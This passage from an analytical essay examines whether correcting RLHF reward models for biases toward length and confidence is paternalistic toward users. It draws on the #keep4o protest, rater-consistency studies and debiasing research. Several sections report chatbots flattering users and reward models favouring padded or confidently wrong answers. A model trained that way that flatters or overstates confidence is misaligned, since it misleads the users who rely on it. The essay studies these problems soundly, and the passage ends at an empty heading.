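OpenAI had the opposite problem a few months later, when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When it later announced that it would retire the model for good, the company explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). The retirement took effect on 13 February 2026.

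In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. In about 27% of them, users expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in about 13%, they said they depended on it for work or other tasks. One user came very close to stating the paternalism objection, comparing OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

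Lai wanted to know why private disappointment had become a protest about rights. She searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or having a say. Of the posts that mentioned a lost choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The difference came mostly from the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", because 51.6% of them used the language of rights. Posts about a lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

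These results are associations, as Lai stresses, and the most striking one comes from 31 posts. People who describe a change as forced on them are already complaining about a lack of choice, so it isn't surprising that they also mention their rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners cared enough to protest in public. The study is good evidence that some users objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to its result, but it can't show how many did.

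*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of complaint over a longer period. It used a language model to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or response quality, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A third of the posts about rights gave no other reason. The posts came from people who had joined a campaign, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

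OpenAI probably wasn't being paternalistic when it removed GPT-4o, at least on Dworkin's definition, which requires the person's own good to be the only motive. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the company had promoted GPT-5 as a single model that would adapt to each request, so that nobody had to pick from a list. Users' welfare was also a consideration, as Wu reports that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

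Another of OpenAI's decisions fits the definition better. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. If the purpose was to protect the user, the company was overriding a choice she had just made.

The protest shows that users can reject a developer's view of what is good for them, and that a developer can misjudge what they value. It doesn't show that GPT-4o served them well, because people would protest at losing something they were merely hooked on as well as something that helped them. The party guest might likewise object if the host took the chips away while she was eating.

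GPT-4o's low use near the end doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI justified retiring the model partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), so most users couldn't have chosen it.

### What it means to treat users like adults

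During the August protest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post about people's attachment to particular models (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He wrote that suddenly removing models that people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He said OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", and that this would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want".

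His standard for what people really want was close to the reflective self. He would be proud of the product if people made progress towards their own goals and grew more satisfied with their lives over the years, even if they relied on it heavily. He thought it would be bad if they felt better after each conversation while the product drew them away, without their noticing, from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". He described all this as his current thinking, not OpenAI's official position.

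OpenAI has also used the phrase in a more permissive sense. In a statement on teenagers' safety, it explains the phrase as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. In October 2025, Altman cited the principle when he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would let people pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025). OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

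The two senses conflict when an adult wants something now that he would later regret. OpenAI should give it to him in the permissive sense, but should sometimes push back in the August sense.

A chatbot can push back openly, by telling a user that his plan looks risky and then helping him if he insists. Most corrections for length or confidence instead remove the kind of answer he likes without explanation, so Altman's principle supports them less than it first appears to.

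### From warmth to length and confidence

Both GPT-4o episodes were mainly about warmth and agreement, but the problem with the timing of feedback in the April update applies more widely. A click records how someone feels about an answer at that moment and misses any harm that comes later. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies more highly while becoming less willing to apologise, and those ratings also came before any consequences.

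Most of the harm from an answer's length comes early. A user who has to read 600 words to find one date loses the time before he clicks, so his click can reflect the loss. Clicks may still mislead if he only glances at the page and judges it by how thorough it looks. Time spent reading is a particularly bad measure of whether the length was justified, because it rises when an answer wastes his time.

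Misplaced confidence usually does its harm later, when the user acts on the answer and it turns out to be wrong. Immediate approval should therefore be a worse guide to how confident an answer ought to be than to how long it ought to be. But the user's mistake here is mostly not knowing that the confidence is misplaced, which the argument about unchecked answers already covers. The two-selves argument adds something only when a person knows that a firm answer is partly a guess and wants it anyway. For example, someone waiting for medical results might press a chatbot to tell her that everything will be fine, and later wish that it had been more careful.

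The August protest is also a warning to developers who shorten answers. One user quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* had talked to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI removed along with GPT-4o, as an only friend. The user complained of getting one sentence instead of "a little paragraph with an exclamation point". The extra words added no information, but they were much of what the user valued. A developer who measured only facts per word would have counted the change as an improvement. The blog's author thinks such people need help that no chatbot can give, and finds the older models' warmth transparently phony. He may be right about the help, but his dislike of the style is as much a matter of taste as their fondness for it.

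Users were able to protest because OpenAI removed a named model on a particular day. If a developer shortens answers a little with each update, few people will notice what has changed or know whom to blame. A lack of protest would then be weak evidence that users agree.

### Raters who take their time

Critics of corrections can accept everything about the April update and still deny that it applies to raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting in passing to a single answer, often one about his own life. A paid rater's job is to compare two answers, following guidelines, and decide which is better. Any flattery in those answers is also aimed at someone else. She seems much closer to the reflective self than the user does, so the gap between what people choose and what serves them may be much smaller for ratings than for clicks.

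Comparison also helps with answers that hold people's attention without giving them much. The reader of the stretched-out explanation kept reading because she didn't know a concise one existed. A rater who sees both versions can pick the concise one. Kleinberg and colleagues derived their result for a platform that observes only how much people consume, and a developer who collects careful comparisons has better information.

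OpenAI's account of April 2025 gives this reply some support. The company's primary reward signal had restrained flattery, and the problem appeared after it added a signal based on users' clicks. But OpenAI did not say that the primary signal came from paid raters. Its A/B tests also measure users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, along with clicks and usage, and the tests as a whole did not reveal the problem. Side-by-side comparisons are evidently not enough when ordinary users in a hurry make them, though paid raters might have done better.

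Even a careful rater can choose a longer answer than users want, because her time has a different value. Reading is her job, so she may lose almost nothing by reading an extra paragraph, while the user has other things to do. In the formula for utility, with W at 1, the concise explanation was worth 4 and the stretched-out one 2.5. If W is 0, as it might be for someone whose employer pays her to read, they are worth 3/0.5 = 6 and 1.5/0.2 = 7.5, so the stretched-out one is better for her. The rater and the user can agree about the value of every paragraph, reflect equally carefully and still prefer different answers.

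Raters who earn a fixed sum for each pair have an incentive to hurry, since every extra minute lowers their hourly pay. They may skim, as Hosking's crowdworkers probably did, and be swayed by how thorough an answer looks. Good pay and enough time would bring raters closer to the reflective self that the critics describe, but they would still be judging by their own considered preferences, not the user's.

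A correction therefore needs a different justification for each kind of data. A developer who trains on clicks or return visits has good reason to suspect that these signals overstate how well an agreeable or long-winded answer serves people. That reason doesn't automatically apply to careful comparisons, so a developer who trains on those needs evidence that her raters' choices differ from what users would endorse later.

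### How to measure the gap

She could get such evidence by asking people twice. Users would choose between a long and a short answer to their own question, use the answer they chose, and say a week later which length they would want next time. If 60% chose the long answer at first and 60% still wanted it a week later, the result would not support a correction. If only 45% still wanted it, many users would have changed their minds after using the answer. Having paid raters judge the same pairs would show whether their verdicts are closer to the users' first choices or to their later ones.

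People also change their minds for no particular reason, as the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did in about a third of repeated comparisons. A similar rate of change among users would therefore mean little unless the changes went mostly in one direction. If as many people switch from short to long as from long to short, the changes are probably noise.

Simulated outcomes like those in *RLHS* (2025) would help more with raters' taste for confident answers than with their taste for long ones. An outcome can show that a confident answer was wrong, but someone who only reads about the outcome hasn't spent her own time on a long answer.

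Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with the time they spent. In the worked case where p is 0.75, the user wanted 2 items and consumed 5, and the 3 unwanted items would indicate how moreish the content was. But they warn against simply minimising this gap, because it is also zero for a person who never visits. They also note that surveys yield far less data than clicks, so a platform could use them mainly to find out how far to trust its other metrics. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement.

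Altman proposed something similar in his August post, noting that ChatGPT can ask users how they are doing with their short-term and long-term goals. Their replies would be more informative than clicks, but flattery could distort them too. For example, the man with the $30,000 business plan would probably report good progress until he tried to sell something.

Measuring how well people do at a task avoids that problem. A developer could give one group longer answers and another group shorter ones, then record whether they filled in a form correctly, how long it took, and whether they had to ask again. To test the effect of a confident tone, she could count how often people acted on a wrong answer. These results don't depend on anyone's mood, and most users would accept them as a fair test of an answer they wanted for a practical purpose. But someone who reads about the Thirty Years' War for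 pleasure has no task to fail at, so the best evidence a developer can get is his own opinion, preferably after he has finished reading.

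## Whether raters' choices express what users want

Developers rarely follow up with users this way and rely mostly on raters. The critics' first premise is that raters' choices are the best available evidence of what users want. But a paid rater often judges answers to someone else's question, follows a developer's instructions, and may never use the finished model. If her choices don't represent those of users, a developer who overrides them isn't overriding users' choices.

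### Who could complain of paternalism

A paid rater has little to complain about if a developer gives her taste less weight. This doesn't restrict her liberty, isn't done for her own good, and doesn't change her pay. The same is true when a developer corrects for her errors.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin distinguishes pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which also restricts others. The distinction helps to identify who might have a better complaint. Unlike the cigarette manufacturer in his example of impure paternalism, who loses a business, the rater loses nothing, although she too helps to make the product and isn't the person protected.

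The comparison works better with the developer as the manufacturer. A developer who corrects ratings is like a cigarette company that voluntarily lowers the nicotine in its cigarettes for its customers' sake. Only the customers lose something they might have wanted. Correcting ratings, if it is paternalistic at all, is therefore pure paternalism towards users.

It is less clear that the correction interferes with users, because they did not choose between the answers. The model belongs to the developer, and users had no more claim to long answers than the child in Dworkin's example had to the father's money. Critics can respond that raters represented users, so overruling raters amounts to overruling users. The objection then depends on how well raters' choices match what users want.

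### What a paid rater's choice records

Some ratings reflect the developer's judgment before anyone corrects them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI used four criteria to select raters, one of which was how well they agreed with its own researchers. Leaving those raters' choices uncorrected would not have kept the company's views out of the model. For an early dataset, Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

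Buyl and colleagues also studied how raters use the freedom their instructions leave them, which the researchers call discretion, by analogy with judges. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, so the rater had to decide which mattered more. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer. When the principles agreed on an answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

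Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters hadn't worked from those 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. A rater could also have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. The data concern safety, so they don't show how often raters depart from instructions about length. But a developer who can't tell why a rater chose an answer has little basis for assuming that a user would choose it too.

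The trained model may also fail to reflect the preferences raters did express. In the harmlessness data, two reward models ranked the principles much as the raters had, reversing the order of 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, no better than before that training. These models were small, and the researchers tested which answers they picked rather than what they wrote.

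Working conditions could also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change what raters reward. If the same stress pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, collecting more ratings won't cancel the effect. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no results yet.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

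Some ratings may express no preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research, which has found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. The paper places ratings on a spectrum according to how much each reveals about what the rater values.

Non-attitudes reveal the least about what a rater wants, because they come from people who have no opinion but have to answer anyway. One rater in PRISM scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Constructed preferences reveal a little more. A rater forms them on the spot from whatever she happens to notice, so she might reasonably decide differently another time. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced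 the first time and evasive the second. Genuine preferences reveal the most, and they stay much the same over time and across different wordings of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe measurement artifacts, where the rating process fails. For example, a rater gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the prompt, probably because she hadn't read it carefully.

Four tests of consistency have been proposed. A rater should give similar scores when she sees the same item again later, when someone rewords it without changing its meaning, and when two answers appear in the opposite order. Her scores for different items that involve the same value should also be consistent with each other. But two raters can pass all four tests while their scores measure different things, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally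 supportive.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. To measure each rater's consistency, they compared how much the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much those scores varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict on each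 request, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

That figure may be too high. Their appendix lists 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% seems to be both counts added together. Removing only the less consistent half would have flipped about 11%. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them could look inconsistent.

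These judgments were about harm, not style. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Random choices also can't produce a preference for longer answers, since longer answers would then win only half the time. But a rater who has no preference between two answers may choose based on whatever is easiest to notice. If enough raters break ties in favour of the longer answer, the data will show a preference for length even though few of them care about it. Letting raters declare a tie would help show whether this is happening.

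### One reward model for many tastes

Even if every rating expressed a genuine preference, developers would still have to combine the ratings. They normally pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them, without accounting for who made each choice.

Suppose that 60% of raters always want the long answer and 40% always want the short one, that users divide the same way, and that the answers are equally good in other respects. The long answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher. If all the raters instead leaned slightly towards length and picked the long answer 60% of the time, the pooled data would look the same and the model would learn the same gap.

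Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive what training does with such a split. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power. If the model starts by giving long and short answers equally often, the odds of a long answer become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. Everyone then gets a long answer 98% of the time, including the people who want short ones.

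| How the developer trains the model | Long answers | Users who want long answers and get one | Users who want short answers and get one | All users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, β = 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| No correction, β = 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference for length removed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that can match the raters' split, as in the second row. Matching the split makes sense for a political question, where a range of answers can reflect the range of opinion. It does little for length, though it may sound fairer, because the model doesn't know which users want short answers and gives many of them to users who don't.

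The table partly supports the critics, because the uncorrected model satisfies the most users of the three. Removing the preference for length lowers the share of users satisfied from 60% to 50%. But the correction gives the minority more of what they want, so only the majority could complain that the developer had overridden their taste. The table also counts everyone equally, since a simple choice between two answers doesn't record how much anyone cares.

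Training can favour the majority even more than this. If a developer shows each pair to five raters and keeps only the majority's pick, the long answer wins about 68% of the time, and the trained model writes long answers 99.95% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting model strongly favours one kind of answer, training can make it almost entirely stop giving the other kind, whatever raters prefer.

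With more than two options, the majority's favorite can lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one reward model to raters with different preferences amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that ranks options by their average position on voters' lists. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers as long, medium, short, and 40% rank them as medium, short, long. If first place earns two points, second place one, and third place none, the long answer averages 1.2 points and the medium one 1.4, so the medium answer wins even though most raters like the long one best.

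That may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on the rule the developer used, and another rule would have picked the long answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters who understand the rule could influence the outcome by misreporting their preferences. Critics therefore can't treat the uncorrected result as simply what users chose.

### How widely people's wishes differ

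Real groups disagree about much more than length. Caoui found from voters' choices that their tastes vary, and people also describe different wishes in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it. For each of the other qualities, fewer than a quarter said they wanted it.

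People disagreed about some qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views they thought models were suppressing.

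The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. They wrote about 40 words each, so they may have wanted things they didn't mention. Two people who classified the same sample of responses agreed only moderately. The categories also left out most of the specific requests about brevity and style, so the analysis can't show how many people wanted short answers.

It is more informative about confidence. Participants quite often asked for a model that admits when it is unsure, whereas Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against answers that expressed uncertainty. Both preferences can be sincere, since someone may want honesty about uncertainty in general and still find a particular hedged answer unhelpful. But a developer who looks only at votes will miss the general preference.

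Many participants also attached conditions to their preferences. One wanted a model to "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A choice between two answers records which one the person picked on that occasion, but not what they would want by default or on request.

Critics can also find support in these responses. About 18% objected to a model that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some of them would presumably object if a developer decided, without telling them, how much they should read.

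### When users do the voting

Critics can reply that the gap between raters and users disappears when users themselves vote. A thumbs-up in a chatbot comes from the person who asked the question, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote on answers to their own questions. According to Arena's *$100M in eight months*, the site has collected more than 82 million votes and has over 10 million visitors a month. The company compares voting on its site to democracy, and when it was called LMArena, it told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models.

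This reply answers the complaint that users never chose anything. If a developer discounts users' votes for their own good, it overrules largely the same people it means to protect. But because the votes are pooled, a user who voted for a short answer may still get long ones if others outvote her. Removing the taste for length would then bring the model closer to her choice.

Voters also use models for different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined 115 of the most active Arena users and found that one asked about only four main topics, mostly history and government, while another asked about more than twenty. An average preference for length is unlikely to suit both users. Arena also reports over 700 million conversations, many times the number of votes, so voters may not be typical even of Arena's visitors.

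The comparison with democracy is also limited. A majority vote is a reasonable way to make decisions that citizens have to share, such as where to build a road, but users don't all have to receive answers of the same length, especially where personal settings let them choose. Even if the majority should set the default, it has no right to decide what everyone else reads.

### Better evidence about users

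Critics can also accept that paid raters represent users poorly and conclude that developers should ask users what they want instead of trusting their own judgment. This is a good reply, because doubts about raters are no reason to trust developers more. If ratings don't reveal what users want, subtracting the effect of length from them won't reveal it either.

Raters can show different preferences when they judge their own conversations. In HUMAINE, a study by the research recruitment company Prolific, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about topics they chose. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that longer answers did not win more often. After adjusting for which model was stronger, answers that were one standard deviation wordier had about 4% lower odds of winning. But better-calibrated answers also did slightly worse, with odds about 9%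 lower. This evidence gives little reason to correct for a taste for length, but the preference for unwarranted confidence remains.

HUMAINE's participants were recruited for a study, so they were somewhere between raters and ordinary users. An AI model scored features such as calibration, and Prolific has a commercial interest in studies of this kind. The study's results still suggest that the preference for longer answers in Arena's 2024 votes may not hold for other people or newer models. They also suggest that developers can't fix the problem just by hiring raters who match their users' age and country, because such characteristics explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

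A more direct check would be to have users and outside raters judge the same answers. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) provides a model. People rated conversations they had just taken part in, and outsiders then rated the same conversations as if they had been the users.

A developer could use the same design to compare raters' and users' taste for longer answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters give length a weight of 0.8, while users judging answers to their own questions give it 0.5. Lowering the weight to 0.5 would bring the model closer to users' choices, so it wouldn't be paternalistic. Lowering it further would need another justification. And if users gave length more weight than raters did, the same reasoning would require the developer to make answers longer.

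## What corrections remove in practice

A model trained on raters' choices can come to favour long answers for at least three reasons, and a correction for length can act on any of them.

The reward model may turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Raters may choose longer answers because they mistakenly assume those are more likely to be correct, which may be why evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Or raters may have a lasting taste for longer answers, one they would keep even if they knew which answers were correct and had time to think.

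In the invented case described earlier, length has a weight of 0.8 in raters' own choices and 0.5 once they know that both answers are correct. If the reward model gives length a weight of 1.2, then 0.4 of that comes from exaggeration, 0.3 from mistaken belief and 0.5 from lasting taste. Lowering the weight to 0.8 restores what raters chose, so critics who want developers to defer to raters should welcome it. Lowering it further to 0.5 corrects a factual mistake, which is weak paternalism at most. The paternalism objection applies fully only below 0.5, where the developer overrides a preference that raters would keep on reflection.

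Few corrections target one of these reasons in particular. Most reduce the influence of length overall, so what they remove depends on how much of that influence came from each reason.

### Reward models that exaggerate

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was among the first close studies of the problem. In one of its datasets, WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But when a reward model trained on these comparisons scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

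Training a language model with that reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. The reward rose too, but only 2% of the gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. On a dataset of technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the gain remained.

They also tried training without a reward model, using a score that rose as an answer approached a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The test used AI models in place of human judges, and these may themselves have been biased toward longer answers.

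The exaggeration seems to come from how reward models learn. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons. Its most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. A minority of easy examples, in which the longer answer won, apparently taught it a rule that it then applied too widely.

The figures of 55.7% and 0.72 measure different things, so they don't show how large the exaggeration was. Raters compared answers that differed in many ways. The reward model scored eight answers from a single language model, which were probably closer in quality, so length could make more of a difference.

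One fix that Singhal and colleagues tried was to give the reward model better evidence, by adding training examples in which an answer to the question asked, even one that raters had rejected, ranked above a good answer to a different question. This cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35, while agreement with raters rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. A correction that removes only exaggeration should have this effect, since the reward model relies less on length but predicts raters' choices at least as well.

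*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people directly by having both judge the same answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. It made each answer longer, aiming to change nothing else, then shortened the result to produce the version for comparison. Because both versions were rewrites, any traces of rewriting would be similar in the two. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study repeated this for other features, such as formatting an answer as a list.

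On average, four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, as did people. The models therefore exaggerated the appeal of length but matched human judgment on structure, even though their preference for structure was stronger.

The training data understates the effect of structure because the answers also differed in other ways. Raters in that data chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no list, so someone looking only at the training data could mistakenly think 89.5% was excessive.

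Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature lost. This removed the models' exaggerated preference for length. They now chose the longer version about 45% of the time, which was closer to people's choices. But the retraining also removed a preference for structure that people shared. The models chose the structured version 10 points less often, and their disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs.

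With about 100 pairs for each feature, both the rise in disagreement and the 3.4-point fall in disagreement on length could be due to chance. People disliked the longer versions, even though Arena voters tend to favour longer answers. This is probably because the rewrites added words without adding information, whereas naturally longer answers usually contain more information. If so, Arena voters favour longer answers partly for their content.

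The last stage of training can magnify a mild taste, so a language model could end up with a stronger taste than its raters have, even if the reward model matched them perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests reward models for a condition under which training amplifies flattery. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the distance penalty. Flattery therefore becomes more common if the average of e^(r/β) is higher for flattering answers than for answers that correct the user.

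The same mathematics applies to length. Suppose that every short answer scores 1.1, while half the long ones score 2 and half score 0. Long answers score lower on average, but if β is 0.2 and the model starts by writing both equally often, it ends up writing long ones 98% of the time, because training favours the highest scores so strongly. Equalising the average scores of long and short answers may therefore not stop a model from becoming long-winded. The extra length is a problem only if the best-scoring long answers don't deserve their scores.

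### Wrong answers that sound sure

Reward models also favour a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, wording each answer both as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy in identifying the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer expressed uncertainty and the wrong one didn't.

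Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the answers the reward models scored, so the models may have exaggerated raters' dislike of hedging or simply reproduced it. The difference hardly matters to the paternalism objection, because someone who wants the right answer doesn't want a wrong one just because it sounds firmer. Correcting the mistake therefore doesn't override any lasting taste.

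Their fix works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each list that lies along it:

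corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model computes its score from what remains after the correction. All five corrected models penalised hedging less and chose hedged correct answers over wrong ones more often. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

Each corrected reward model still preferred the direct version on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and preferred the hedged version where it had ranked them wrongly. This correction leaves room for a taste for firm answers when the firmness is justified, which makes it easier to defend than one that rewards caution in general.

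The right strength of correction varies between models, however. In a related test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could pick the correct answer. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Applying the correction at half strength kept the second model at 0.35.

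### Corrections that go too far

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, compared several length corrections on the WebGPT data. One, balancing, discards comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. Another splits the score into a quality part and a length part and drops the latter. Their own method keeps both parts but adjusts how much length counts according to the question.

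| Reward model | Agreement with raters overall | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length part dropped | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing more than doubled the errors on comparisons where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these comparisons "length-sensitive" and argue that some questions call for more detail, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. But they sorted the comparisons by which answer won, not by what the question asked for, so the group would also include cases where a rater chose a padded answer because it looked authoritative. Any correction that gives length less weight will tend to cause more errors in this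 group, so the doubling alone doesn't prove that balancing went too far.

The fall in overall agreement is more informative, because removing only exaggeration should have made the reward model better at predicting raters' choices. Balancing may have also removed some of what raters wanted, though discarding training data can itself lower accuracy. Agreement with raters can't show whether balancing removed a mistaken belief or a lasting taste, because correcting either is meant to make the reward model disagree with raters.

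The effect carried over to the language models. The model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before RLHF, even though raters in this dataset slightly preferred longer answers. The model trained with the question-dependent method averaged 228 tokens. That method looks like the best compromise, but its gain in agreement with raters was not reliable, since with two other base models it agreed with them slightly less often than an uncorrected reward model did.

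Some corrections assume from the start that any influence of length is an error. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. It assumes that, on average, an answer's true quality doesn't depend on its length. Exaggeration, mistaken belief and lasting taste therefore all count as bias, as does any real merit that longer answers tend to have. The correction raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by 3.1 points on average and brought their rankings of language models closer to human preferences, so many of those reward models probably did overrate length.

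Huang's correction looks less favourable on a benchmark that separates cases where the correct answer is the plainer one from cases where it is the more elaborately styled one. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the correction to a reward model called FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the plainer answer was correct, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the more elaborate one was. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly exchanged one set of mistakes for another. Shinoda and colleagues propose instead suppressing a small number of neurons that track style. This avoided the exchange in FsfairX, but mainly because it changed very little in either kind of case.

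By 2026, some reward models had overcorrected and penalised length. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, using wrong answers of about 184 words, correct ones of about 171 words, and correct ones padded to about 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for wordiness.

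Nobody who needs a problem solved wants a wrong answer because it is shorter. Removing these reward models' bias against length means giving long answers more credit, and the method that Fein and colleagues used for hedging also did this. A developer may now need to undo an earlier correction, whereas critics and defenders of corrections both tend to picture a developer cutting back on answers that raters liked.

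### When one habit replaces another

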